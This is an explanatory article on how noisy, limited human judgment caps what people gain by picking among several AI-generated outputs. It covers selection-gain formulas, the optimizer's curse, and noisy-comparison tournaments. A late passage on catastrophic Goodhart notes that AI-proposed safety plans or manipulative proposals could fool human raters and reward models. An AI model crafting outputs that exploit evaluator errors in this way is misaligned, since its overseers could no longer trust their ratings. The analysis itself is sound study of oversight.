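# How noisy judgment and limited comparison cap what people gain by choosing among AI options

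## What a person does when choosing among AI outputs

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code from a written request, called a prompt, and many return several outputs for the person to choose from. Someone who asks an image tool for a poster of a lighthouse in a storm gets four pictures in a grid, looks them over and keeps one. In 2024, the image generator Midjourney had buttons for this step, labeled U1 to U4. Each number stands for one of the four images, according to the technology site Android Authority, and the buttons separate the selected image from its grid, according to Midjourney's help page *Upscalers*. Adobe's image generator Firefly returns four variations with its Image 3 and Image 4 models and a single picture with Image 4 Ultra and Image 5, according to Adobe's *Generate images from text descriptions*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a "Best of N" feature that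 generates several responses to one task. OpenAI advises users to pick the best one or, on harder tasks, to combine parts of several.

The arrangement is also common outside design and programming. In *Atria Dawn*'s (2026) review of AI-assisted work, "AI proposes, human selects" accounted for 55.4% of decisions about methods and parameters. Part of its appeal is the idea that a person who makes the final pick stays in charge, however much of the work the machine did. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, describe selection in image tools as a "critical human-in-the-loop stage", the point at which human judgment decides which ideas go forward. A related hope appears in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, where Eric Drexler has proposed "open agencies" in which generative models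 produce diverse proposals and varied critics help select among them.

The value of choosing depends on how well the person can judge the options. Someone who points at a grid of four pictures with their eyes shut does no better than chance, while someone who sees every difference that matters takes the best of the four each time. Most people presumably fall between the two. Even a perfect judge can only choose from what the system offers, which is why *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) classes systems of this kind under "limited control", because the person chooses but the AI sets the range of possible outcomes.

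### What a pick adds

The selector is the person who picks, and the option set is the group of options the selector sees for one decision. An option's true quality is how good it is, after full consideration, by the standard the selector is trying to apply. That standard can be subjective. For the lighthouse poster, it may simply be what the selector would like best after living with the pictures for a week, while for a piece of code it may be whether the program works and a colleague can read it. The spread is the standard deviation of true quality within the set, which measures how much the options differ in quality.

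The selector chooses based on how good each option seems at the time. This impression contains error, since the selector never sees true quality directly. The numbers below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are invented.

| Picture | True quality | Error in today's impression | How good it seems today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −5 | 65 |
| B | 64 | +4 | 68 |
| C | 58 | +1 | 59 |
| D | 48 | −2 | 46 |

The selector chooses B, although A is better. None of the errors is large, but A and B are only 6 points apart, so underestimating A by 5 and overestimating B by 4 is enough to reverse their order.

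Judgment accuracy, written r, is the correlation across options between how good they seem and how good they are. A value of 1 means that impressions track true quality perfectly, and 0 means that they carry no information about it. In this set r is high, at 0.92, even though the selector did not choose the best picture. Much of that correlation comes from D, which is plainly the weakest. Without D, r among the remaining three falls to 0.65. A selector can be very good at rejecting bad options and mediocre at choosing among good ones, and a single value of r does not show this difference unless one knows how varied the options were.

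The most important quantity here is the selection gain, which is how much better the chosen option is, on average, than one picked at random from the set. The four pictures average 60, so that is what random picks would average in the long run. Choosing B gives 64, a gain of 4, while a perfect judge would have gained 10. The selector's errors vary from morning to morning. On a second morning the selector might recognize A as the best and gain the full 10, and on a third might prefer C and do 2 points worse than the random average. The average gain over those three mornings is 4. One good pick is weak evidence of a selector's skill, because a person choosing at random would also pick A one time in four.

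Random choice is the right baseline because it separates the selector's contribution from the system's. If a model writes four excellent drafts, anyone who picks one gets an excellent draft, but may have added nothing by choosing. The selector's possible gain also depends on how much the options differ in quality. If four pictures all scored between 59 and 61, even a perfect judge would gain less than two points over a random pick. Users can sometimes adjust how varied the options are. Midjourney's *Creating on Web*, for example, describes a setting that controls variety for more diverse outputs. But more varied pictures don't always differ more in quality, which is the only variation a selector can gain from.

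Selection gain can also be expressed as an effective number of options, which is how many options a perfect judge would need to reach the same gain. Suppose a perfect judge saw only two of the four pictures, drawn at random. The better of the two would average 66, a gain of 6. A selector who averages a gain of 4 with all four pictures therefore has an effective number of options between one and two. The gain depends on accuracy, spread and the size of the set, and follows a well-known formula.

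*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures steering by the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the outcome somebody actually reached. The steering power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that probability. A random draw from the grid matches picture A one time in four, so choosing A counts as two bits. Half of the grid equals or beats B, so choosing B counts as one. Even a flawless choice from k equally likely options counts for at most log₂ k bits, and each doubling of the set adds no more than one. A prompt that names one subject out of a thousand equally likely ones does about ten bits of steering before the grid appears. The comparison is rough, because it puts what the prompt narrows down and what the pick narrows down on one scale, but it shows that a pick from four can account for only a small share of the steering.

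### Why two judgments of the same option differ

Two people look at the same grid, and one takes B while the other takes C. The next day the first person looks again and takes A. Disagreements like these have three possible sources, and they mean very different things for the value of the pick. It helps to write the impression as a sum:

how good an option seems = its quality by a common standard + the selector's taste + shared bias + selector noise

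Selector noise is random error in how good an option seems to the selector, and it varies from one occasion to another. It can come from bad light, for example, or from having just looked at something ugly. Because these errors don't consistently push judgments up or down, averaging repeated judgments reduces them. The typical error of an average of nine independent judgments is a third of that of a single judgment.

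Taste is a lasting difference between people. The person who took C may like busy compositions, may still rate C at 72 after any amount of reflection, and may choose it again next week. If they are choosing a poster for their own wall, this is not an error, because true quality is defined by the selector's own standard. The two people in the example can therefore disagree and both be right. But a designer choosing for a client, or a rater paid by a company to judge outputs on behalf of the public, is trying to apply someone else's standard, so the peculiarities of their own taste become a source of error.

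Shared bias is error that many judges make in the same direction. For example, a longer draft may strike nearly everyone as better researched than it is. Chen and Jiao describe another possible shared bias. They propose that people who see many designs at once form an implicit average of the set and drift toward the options nearest to it, even when they mean to choose by personal taste. If so, averaging the judgments of a hundred people would not remove the error, because they would all tend to err in the same direction.

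Only the random part of a judgment is noise in the strict sense, and different tests pick up different parts. When one person judges the same options twice, taste and shared bias are present both times, so any change comes from selector noise. Researchers call the consistency between the two rounds self-agreement, or test-retest agreement. When two people judge the same options, their disagreement mixes noise with taste. Neither comparison can reveal a shared bias, because a shared bias makes people agree, so high agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. To find a bias, one can change something that shouldn't matter, such as a picture's position in the grid, and see whether the picks move with it, or check the picks against an outside standard, such as whether the code runs.

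A selector may have a private habit, such as favouring saturated colours, that they would disown on reflection. Because the habit recurs every time, a test-retest check can't distinguish it from taste, even though it harms their choices as a bias would. Telling taste from a bad habit requires knowing what the person would endorse after "full consideration", which no experiment observes directly.

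### What holds the gain down

Noise in a person's judgment does more harm when the quality gaps between options are small. The 6-point gap between posters A and B may be large enough for a careful judge but too small for a hurried one. In perception research, the just-noticeable difference is the quality gap at which a judge picks the better of two options 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. When a model's outputs differ in quality by less than that, most picks among them are close to chance, even though the pictures may look different from one another.

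People often evaluate only some of the options on the screen, which also limits what they gain by choosing. The options they seriously consider are their consideration set, and adding options outside it doesn't help them. However well they judge, someone who opens only C and D can do no better than 58, which is below the average of all four options.

A person must also be consistent, which means making choices that fit a single ranking as well as giving the same answer when asked again. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two options is better, and over several of them a person may prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. Those choices fit no ranking, so the picture that survives depends on the order of the comparisons. Selectors also need stamina, because few people use these tools only once. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) describes a lawsuit, Allen v. Perlmutter, over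 an image that took more than 600 prompts to Midjourney. At four pictures a prompt, one person would have more than 2,400 pictures to judge, and their judgment may get worse along the way.

Adding options increases the most a person can gain by choosing, since a larger set is more likely to contain something excellent. But it also gives the person more to compare and creates more chances for a mediocre option to seem better than it is. Some researchers argue that large sets also cause choice overload, in which people are less satisfied, put off the decision or choose worse.

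### Selecting well and feeling in control

How much a person gains by choosing among AI outputs can differ from how much in charge they feel. Someone who studies forty pictures and leaves satisfied may have done little better than a random draw, while someone who glances at four and feels indifferent may have gotten most of the available gain. Shared bias makes this mismatch hard to notice, because people experience a bias they are unaware of as their own preference.

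Control also has separate parts that a single question about it would not distinguish. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) describes an editor named Atelier, in which the AI proposes edits that the user can adjust, reject or remove. The paper argues that evaluations of such tools should separate control over execution from control over framing, meaning influence over how the proposals took shape, and both of these from authorship. Someone who takes one picture from a grid and changes nothing has a narrow kind of control over execution and almost no control over framing beyond the wording of the prompt.

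Copyright law shows that authorship can be separate from the other two. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), concluded that a user does not become the author of an output just by writing prompts or by selecting one output from options they did not control. The Office compared rerunning a revised prompt to rolling the dice again. As Mondaq notes, copyright could still protect work in which a person creatively selects, coordinates or arranges material, and Allen v. Perlmutter tests the boundary. The court's decision will not settle how much a person's choice improves the result, because someone with perfect judgment could still have no claim to authorship.

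Some users also have an AI do the judging. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a programmer describes asking Codex for four versions of each piece of code, then giving all four and the original request to a second AI model, which tells him which version fits best. He still makes the final click, but unless he checks the recommendation and sometimes overrules it, the accuracy of the judgment is the second model's rather than his own.

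## How much a noisy judge gains from more options, in theory

If true quality and selector noise both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the selection gain is a simple product:

selection gain = spread × r × e(k)

The last term, e(k), is the average value of the highest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. If the quality of an image model's outputs has a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect judge who sees sixteen of them gains an average of 17.7 points over a random pick. A selector whose judgment accuracy r is 0.5 gains half as much.

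### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the true quality of the model's pictures for one prompt follows a normal distribution. The selector's impression of each picture is its true quality plus a random error. The errors average zero and don't depend on the picture's quality. Their standard deviation, called "noise" in the formulas below, is the same for every picture. There is no separate term for taste because true quality is already defined by the selector's own standard. This setup leaves out shared bias, which comes later.

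Impressions vary more than true quality does, because the errors add variation. Independent variances add up, so the standard deviation of the impressions is √(spread² + noise²). A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and since the errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance between quality and impression is just spread². Dividing it by spread and by √(spread² + noise²) gives the judgment accuracy:

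r = spread / √(spread² + noise²)

The selector picks the picture that makes the best impression. On average, the highest of k normal draws is e(k) standard deviations above the mean, so the winner seems better than the average picture by √(spread² + noise²) × e(k).

Only part of that lead is real. When quality and noise are both normally distributed, the average true quality of pictures rises linearly with the impression they make. Each point of apparent lead corresponds on average to spread² / (spread² + noise²) points of real lead, a fraction equal to r². The same fraction applies to the winner, because the selector goes by impressions alone and the other pictures' impressions carry no information about its quality. The real lead is therefore r² × √(spread² + noise²) × e(k). Since √(spread² + noise²) equals spread / r, this reduces to spread × r × e(k).

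When candidates' scores and values are jointly normal, an imperfect judge obtains a share r of a perfect judge's gain, whatever the number of options. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on AI agents for machine learning, proves this. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has the same result for language models that pick the best of several outputs, and calls this share the recovery rate.

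*Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that if impression correlates with quality at r, the gap in impression between two randomly drawn options correlates with their gap in quality at the same r. A selector therefore picks the better of the two with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 75% when r is 0.71 and 65% when r is 0.45. For a pair with a fixed gap in quality, the just-noticeable difference in this model is about 0.95 times the noise.

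### When noise is as large as the spread

If the lighthouse pictures have a spread of 10 points and the selector's noise is also 10, then r is 10/√200, or 0.71. With four pictures, the selector gains 7.3 points and a perfect judge would gain 10.3. With sixteen, the selector gains 12.5 points and a perfect judge would gain 17.7.

The table gives gains in units of the spread, along with the effective number of options for each noisy selector.

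| Options shown (k) | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, noise equal to spread (r = 0.71) | Effective number | Gain, noise twice the spread (r = 0.45) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 3.9 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 5.8 | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.46 | 8.6 | 0.93 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 12.7 | 1.05 | 4.1 |

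In this model, an extra option never lowers the average gain, but each one adds less than the one before. This holds only while noise stays constant. If a selector judges sixteen pictures less carefully than four, r falls as k rises, and the extra options may not make up for the lost accuracy.

The returns shrink because e(k) grows roughly as √(2 ln k). The chance that a single standard normal draw exceeds a height t falls off about as fast as exp(−t²/2). The best of k draws tends to land near the height that only one draw in k exceeds, so setting exp(−t²/2) equal to 1/k and solving for t gives √(2 ln k). This approximation is always somewhat too high, giving 2.35 against a true value of 1.77 for sixteen options and 3.72 against 3.24 for a thousand, but it grows at about the right rate. To double the gain from sixteen options, a perfect judge would need nearly 3,000.

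### Counting the choice in bits

A selector choosing among sixteen pictures with an r of 0.71 gains 1.25 spreads, slightly less than a perfect judge would gain from six. Yudkowsky's measure of steering counts a perfect choice among k options as log₂ k bits. By extension, a noisy selector's choice counts as the base-two logarithm of the effective number of options, meaning the number from which a perfect judge would gain as much. For sixteen options at r = 0.71, that is 2.5 bits out of a possible 4.

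For large sets, multiplying √(2 ln k) by r gives the same result as replacing k with k^(r²), so the effective number of options is approximately k^(r²), or r² × log₂ k bits. Because r is squared, the bits fall faster than r does. As the set grows large, each doubling adds half a bit when r is 0.71 and a fifth of a bit when r is 0.45. At the set sizes in the table, the gains are slightly larger, about 0.6 and 0.3 bits per doubling.

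Yudkowsky's definition measures optimisation in bits that depend only on the outcome's rank. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that reviews several such measures, achieving the second-best of eight outcomes counts as two bits. The post objects that this number ignores how good the outcomes are. It argues that coming second out of three should count for more when second place is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than third. It also calls for a measure that stays the same when the quality scores are rescaled or a constant is added to all of them.

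The effective number meets both requirements because it is based on the size of the gain divided by the spread. But converting a gain into a number of options assumes a normal distribution, so the result in bits is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Why similar options cost twice

Judgment accuracy depends on the options as well as the person. Someone whose noise stays at 10 points has an r of 0.89 when the options have a spread of 20 points, 0.71 when the spread is 10, and 0.45 when it is 5.

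Writing r out in the gain formula shows the effect:

selection gain = spread² / √(spread² + noise²) × e(k)

When options become more alike in quality, choosing well is worth less and is also harder. If the judge's noise equals the spread in quality, halving the spread cuts the gain to 32% of what it was, while a perfect judge would keep half. When the noise is much larger than the spread, each further halving removes about three quarters of the gain.

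On the picture scale, the selector gains 12.5 points from sixteen options when their spread is 10, but 3.9 points when their spread is 5. The same selector would gain about as much, 4.0 points, from just two options with a spread of 10.

This can shrink a person's contribution even as the results improve. Suppose a new version of the image model raises the average picture's score from 60 to 75 and narrows the spread from 10 to 5. With sixteen pictures and a noise of 10, the selected picture scores 78.9 on average, up from 72.5 with the old version, but the selector's contribution falls from 12.5 points to 3.9.

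Reducing noise often helps more than adding options. If the selector in the original example could halve their noise, perhaps by taking more time or averaging several judgments, the gain from sixteen pictures would rise from 12.5 points to 15.8. They would need nearly fifty pictures to gain that much with the original noise.

### The winner looks better than it is

The selector judges the winner of the sixteen pictures to be 25 points better than average, but it is really 12.5 points better. The other 12.5 points are noise, because the winner usually won partly by being good and partly by getting a lucky error.

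Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, with errors that average zero, the recommended option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that does not assume a normal curve. The recommended option's true value is no higher than that of the truly best option, so its estimate exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best option's true value. Its estimate is also at least as high as the best option's estimate. The overstatement is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero.

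The curse is worst when the options are equally good, because the winner's lead is then all error. For this case, with normal errors, Smith and Winkler found that the average disappointment is 0.85 times the noise with three alternatives, 1.03 times with four and 1.54 times with ten. These are the same values of e(k) as before, but here they measure only luck. A person choosing among ten equally good drafts would believe that one was clearly better than the rest.

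Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less quickly than the 2006 paper reported. In one example, three alternatives are evenly spaced in value. When the spacing equals the noise, the average disappointment is 0.54 times the noise, and the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. When the spacing is three times the noise, the disappointment falls to 0.07 times the noise and the success rate rises to 98%. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for the first case, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

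An error that raises or lowers every option's score by the same amount doesn't change the choice. If the selector is in a good mood and rates all sixteen pictures 5 points too high, the ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler make the related point that positively correlated errors reduce the disappointment. Their example is several plans for one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

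The exact shape of the error distribution matters little with few options but more with many. If the errors are independent and share one distribution, the overstatement with k options cannot exceed (k − 1)/√(2k − 1) times their standard deviation. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) traces this limit to work from 1954. With four options the limit is 1.13, compared with 1.03 for normal errors. With sixteen it is 2.69, compared with 1.77.

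Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to pull each estimate toward what one expected beforehand. In the normal model, this means multiplying every apparent lead by r², so the selector with sixteen pictures should halve the 25 points. This corrects the expectation but doesn't change the choice, because shrinking all the leads by the same factor preserves their order.

### Uneven and coarse judgments

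The correction does change the choice when some options are harder to judge than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post that explains the paper for general readers, imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One is labelled 50, which is accurate to within a coin. The estimates on the other nine can be off by almost 20, and the highest is 60. The commenter had drawn those nine estimates at random for boxes that all held 45 coins, so choosing the highest estimate meant getting about 5 fewer coins than the box labelled 50 held.

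*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) shows that picking the best-looking option is the right policy when the errors are normal and equally large for all options. When the size of the errors varies between options, the same policy can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best available policy. In the paper's example, the selector sees the exact value of all but a handful of options, yet one of the noisy options almost always looks best. A selector does much better by discarding the options that are hardest to judge and picking the best-looking of the rest. AI outputs also vary in how hard they are to judge. For example, a selector may be able to check a two-page answer but only skim a forty-page report.

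Coarse judgment also departs from the normal model. Suppose a selector can tell perfectly whether a picture is above or below average, but nothing finer, and picks at random among the above-average ones. This two-level verdict has a high correlation with true quality, 0.80. The formula would give a gain of 0.82 spreads from four options and 1.41 from sixteen. The actual gains are 0.70 and 0.80, and adding more options would never raise the gain above 0.80. After the first few pictures there is nearly always an above-average one, and the selector can't distinguish a good one from a superb one.

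*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* compares the normal formula with a real language-model judge. Under the formula, a judge that accurate should have recovered 27% of a perfect judge's gain, but it recovered 21%. The paper attributes the shortfall mainly to scores that come in a few discrete steps, which lets options tie for first place, and suggests that the judge's noise may also vary with the quality of the output. People who sort options into "fine" and "not fine" before choosing would presumably fall short of the formula too.

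Quality sometimes takes only a few values. If a piece of code either works or doesn't, and each version has a 50% chance of working, a perfect judge gains at most one spread however many versions they see, because a second working version adds nothing to the first. For options like this, the lower rows of the table overstate the gain even for a perfect judge.

### Errors with heavy tails

The normal distribution has such thin tails that fewer than one in a hundred of the draws above four standard deviations exceed five. A picture that seems extraordinarily good to the judge therefore most likely combines fairly high quality with a fairly lucky error, since an extreme value of either alone would be much rarer. In the normal model, the gain keeps growing with k because, however large the set, part of each new winner's extra appeal is, on average, real quality.

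Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, showed that more selection can stop helping when errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the judge's impression of an option as its true quality plus an independent error, and ask how good the options are whose impression exceeds some threshold. If enormous errors are much easier to come by than enormous quality, nearly every option above a very high threshold got there by error. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the choice therefore rises at first, then falls back to that of a random pick.

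Picking the best of k options has the same limit, since a larger k works like a higher threshold. A companion post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gives the exact conditions. The error distribution must be subexponential, roughly meaning that its tail falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, and the tail of true quality must be thinner by a sufficient margin. If the errors instead have a tail thinner than exponential, as normal or bounded errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the choice grows without limit as k increases.

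A separate analysis, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), also finds that the harm from errors depends on how they are distributed. With normal errors, the correlation between apparent and actual quality weakens among the top-scoring options, but extremely slowly. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than that of quality, the damage can be severe.

As a simplified example, suppose the selector whose noise equals the spread also has a 1% chance of being completely fooled by any given option, so that it seems better than every ordinary option whatever its quality. When that happens, the selector picks an option of average quality and gains nothing. The gain is then the ordinary gain multiplied by 0.99 to the power k, the chance that none of the k options fools them.

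| Options shown (k) | Gain without gross errors | Chance that no option fools the selector | Gain with gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 96% | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 85% | 1.06 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 53% | 0.87 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 8% | 0.15 |

The gain peaks at 1.08 spreads with about 22 options, then declines. The rare errors barely reduce the gain from a grid of four pictures, but with several hundred options they leave the selector little better off than picking at random.

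Whether human judges make errors like these probably depends on the kind of option. Someone choosing a poster for their own wall is unlikely to be very wrong, because they only have to decide whether they like it and they can see all of it. Such errors are more likely with code and long reports, since a fluent report that relies on an invented source can seem excellent to a reader who doesn't check it. The hardest options to judge are in Thomas and Kwa's example, where people use AI to produce plans for making AI safe and keep whichever plan humans rate highest. They argue that, since nobody knows whether the quality of such plans has heavy tails, it would be safer to make sure that the raters' errors don't.

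Small studies would have trouble detecting rare gross errors. If a judge makes a gross error in 1% of judgments, a sample of fifty has a 61% chance of containing none. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined reward models, which are AI systems trained to score outputs as people would, and found errors consistent with thin tails. This is mildly reassuring about the models it measured, but it is little evidence about a tired person who has read dozens of drafts.

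The heavy-tail result also assumes that the judge's error is independent of quality, which Thomas and Kwa call a very strong assumption. More ambitious plans, for example, are likely to vary more in quality and be harder to evaluate. Sometimes dependence between error and quality helps the judge, as with formal mathematical proofs, which are easy to check. A reviewer of their post objected that the worrying cases look nothing like random noise, because a cleverly manipulative proposal would break the usual link between a judge's opinion and the truth.

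If a judge's errors are independent of quality, choosing the option it rates highest is never worse on average than picking at random, because for any given error a better option gets a higher rating. When errors depend on quality, choosing this way can be worse than picking at random, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose that nine drafts in ten are worth 60 points and the judge rates them exactly. The rest are worth 40, and the judge rates them 75 half the time and 5 the other half, which averages out to 40. A random draft is worth 58 on average. The judge's choice from two drafts is also worth 58 on average, but each additional draft lowers that value, to 56.3 with four drafts and 48.8 with sixteen, because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad draft rated 75.

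## How many noisy comparisons it takes to find the best option, in theory

The formulas so far describe a selector who forms one impression of each option and keeps the one that seems best. A more careful selector can compare options two at a time and repeat the comparison when a pair seems close. Each repeat takes time, and the theory of noisy comparisons estimates how many comparisons a selector needs before the final pick is probably the best option.

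### Models of a single comparison

The starting point of Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) is that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone, a psychologist, concluded that the impression each thing makes fluctuates, and he built his scale of quality so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. Their standard deviation is what this reference calls selector noise. In his simplest case, where both options have the same noise and their errors are unrelated, the chance of picking the better option depends only on the gap in quality divided by the noise:

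chance of picking the better option = Φ(gap / (√2 × noise))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 appears because a comparison contains two errors, one for each option. If the noise is 10 points, the better option wins 76% of the time when the gap is also 10 points and 60% when the gap is 3.6. The better of posters A and B, which were 6 points apart, wins 66% of the time.

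The errors may also be related, as when a generous mood lifts both options and cancels out of the comparison. If half of each error's variance comes from a shared mood, the noise in the comparison falls from √2 times the noise in a single judgment to the same level as that noise, and a 10-point gap gives the right answer 84% of the time. Contrast between two things seen side by side has the opposite effect and exaggerates the difference. For complex objects such as handwriting or children's drawings, Thurstone thought it safe to treat the errors as unrelated.

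The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each option a positive strength. An option of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a / (a + b), so an option three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of the time. In 1959 Duncan Luce extended the rule to larger sets, where the chance of picking an option is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. An option of strength 3 among three others of strength 1 is chosen half the time. If strength grows exponentially with quality, the Bradley–Terry curve and Thurstone's differ by less than one percentage point once their scales match, so which model is used hardly affects the counts below. Both models assume that every option can be placed on a single scale of quality, but people's choices do not always fit such a scale.

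### Repeats that settle one pair

Suppose the better option wins each comparison with probability p, and the selector repeats the comparison n times and goes with the majority. If the repeats are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a wrong majority at no more than exp(−2n(p − ½)²). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

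n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

For a 5% chance of error, this gives 150 comparisons when the better option wins 60% of the time, 24 when the options differ by the just-noticeable difference, and 23 when the better option wins 76% of the time.

The bound is cautious because it covers the worst case. Counting the outcomes exactly gives less than half as many comparisons. A selector can save more by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a routine that, after each comparison, updates the probability that one option is better and stops when that probability is high or low enough. This means stopping when one option leads by a set number of wins, which is eight, five and three for the rows of the following table.

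| Gap, if noise is 10 points | Better option wins | Repeats by the bound | Repeats by exact count | Average repeats with early stopping, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 60% | 150 | 67 | 40 |
| 6 | 66.4% | 56 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 76% | 23 | 9 | 6 |

To set the required lead, the selector has to know how often they are right, which people choosing among pictures seldom do.

For small gaps, the bound is roughly 2π × ln(1/δ) × (noise/gap)², so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons. At δ = 0.05, a gap of 1 point with noise of 10 requires almost 1,900 comparisons. Smaller gaps also matter less, since choosing the wrong option when the gap is 1 point loses only that point.

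### From two options to many

With k options, the simplest method is to keep a running favourite. The selector compares the first option with the second, compares the winner with the third, and so on, for k − 1 comparisons in all. Without noise, this always finds the best option. With noise, the best option may lose any comparison it enters, and one loss eliminates it. The number of comparisons it enters depends on where it appears. Suppose there are eight pictures and the better one of any pair wins 76% of the time. The best picture must win seven times in a row if it comes first, which happens 15% of the time, but only once if it comes last. If its position is random, the method picks it 36% of the time.

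A selector can keep the total chance of error to at most δ by repeating each comparison until its own chance of error is about δ/k. This takes on the order of k × log(k/δ) comparisons, so the number per option grows with k. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) showed in *Computing with Noisy Information* that this growth is avoidable. If each comparison is independently right with at least some fixed probability above one half, finding the best of k options takes on the order of k × log(1/δ) comparisons, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Ranking all the options does take on the order of k × log(k/δ) comparisons, so a selector who wants only the best one should not rank the rest.

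One method is a knockout tournament in which each game is one comparison and later rounds have more games. Options pair off and play one game, the winners play best of three, the next winners best of five, and so on. Since each round has half as many pairs as the last, the total stays below three comparisons per option. If the best option wins each game 76% of the time, it wins the tournament at least 48% of the time, however many options enter. In a knockout of single games, its chance would keep falling as more options entered, to 19% with 64 options. To reach a higher success rate, the selector multiplies the number of games in every round by a factor proportional to log(1/δ).

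The knockout can use early stopping. Take the eight pictures again, with a 76% win rate in every pair and a target of 95%.

1. The pictures form four pairs. The selector compares each pair until one picture leads by three wins, which takes 5.4 comparisons on average and gives the right answer 96.9% of the time.
2. The four winners form two pairs. Each match now runs until one picture leads by four wins, which takes 7.5 comparisons and is right 99% of the time.
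3. The last two pictures play a final under the same rule.

The best picture wins all three of its matches 95% of the time, and the whole procedure takes about 44 comparisons.

| Method, eight options, 76% win rate | Comparisons | Chance of ending with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0 | 12.5% |
| Running favourite, one comparison each | 7 | 36% |
| Knockout, one comparison each | 7 | 44% |
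| Knockout, best of 1, 3 and 5 | 15 | 59% |
| Knockout, best of 11, 15 and 19 | 93 | 95% |
| Knockout, leads of three, four and four | 44 on average | 95% |

If the better picture wins only 60% of the time, the running favourite method finds the best picture 19% of the time and the single-game knockout finds it 22% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 327 comparisons on average, with required leads of nine, ten and twelve. At ten seconds each, they take nearly an hour.

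Cleverer methods can reduce these numbers, but not below a minimum. Zhu and colleagues prove that any method that finds the best of k options with an error rate of at most δ, whatever the options' true order, must average at least (k − 1) × ln(1/(4δ)) / D comparisons in the worst case. D is (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)) and measures how much one comparison reveals. For eight options and a 5% error rate, the minimum average is 19 comparisons when p is 76% and 139 when it is 60%.

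They also show that the number of comparisons needed approaches k × ln(1/δ) / D as the permitted error δ shrinks. The running-favourite method with repeated comparisons needs k × ln(k/δ) / D, which is twice as many for a thousand options and a permitted error of one in a thousand. Their method runs a tournament on a small random sample, compares every other option with the sample's winner, and holds a second tournament among those that beat it. Most options drop out after a single match against a strong rival.

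The fixed win rate is the least realistic part of these results. When the quality of eight options follows a normal curve, the best is on average 0.57 standard deviations better than the second best. If the noise has the same standard deviation as quality, the best beats the second best only about 66% of the time, while comparisons between the best and the worst are nearly always right. The final is therefore harder than the example assumes, and most early matches are easier. Choosing the wrong picture in the final also matters less than the success rates suggest, because the second-best picture still gives the selector most of the available gain.

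### Settling for good enough

If two options are equally good, a method that must find the single best one may never stop. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, instead look for an option that the best one beats at most ½ + ε of the time. In Thurstone's model with noise of 10 points, an ε of 0.1 means the chosen option is within 3.6 points of the best. With k options, their method finds such an option with probability at least 1 − δ using on the order of (k/ε²) × log(1/δ) comparisons.

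The method is again a knockout, with the allowed loss divided among the rounds. In each match, the selector may pick the worse option if it is within a set margin of the better one. This margin shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/3) each round, so that the margins of all rounds add up to ε. Smaller margins require about 1.6 times as many repeats per pair each round, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Since the number of pairs halves, each round needs about 0.8 times as many comparisons as the one before, and the total stays proportional to k.

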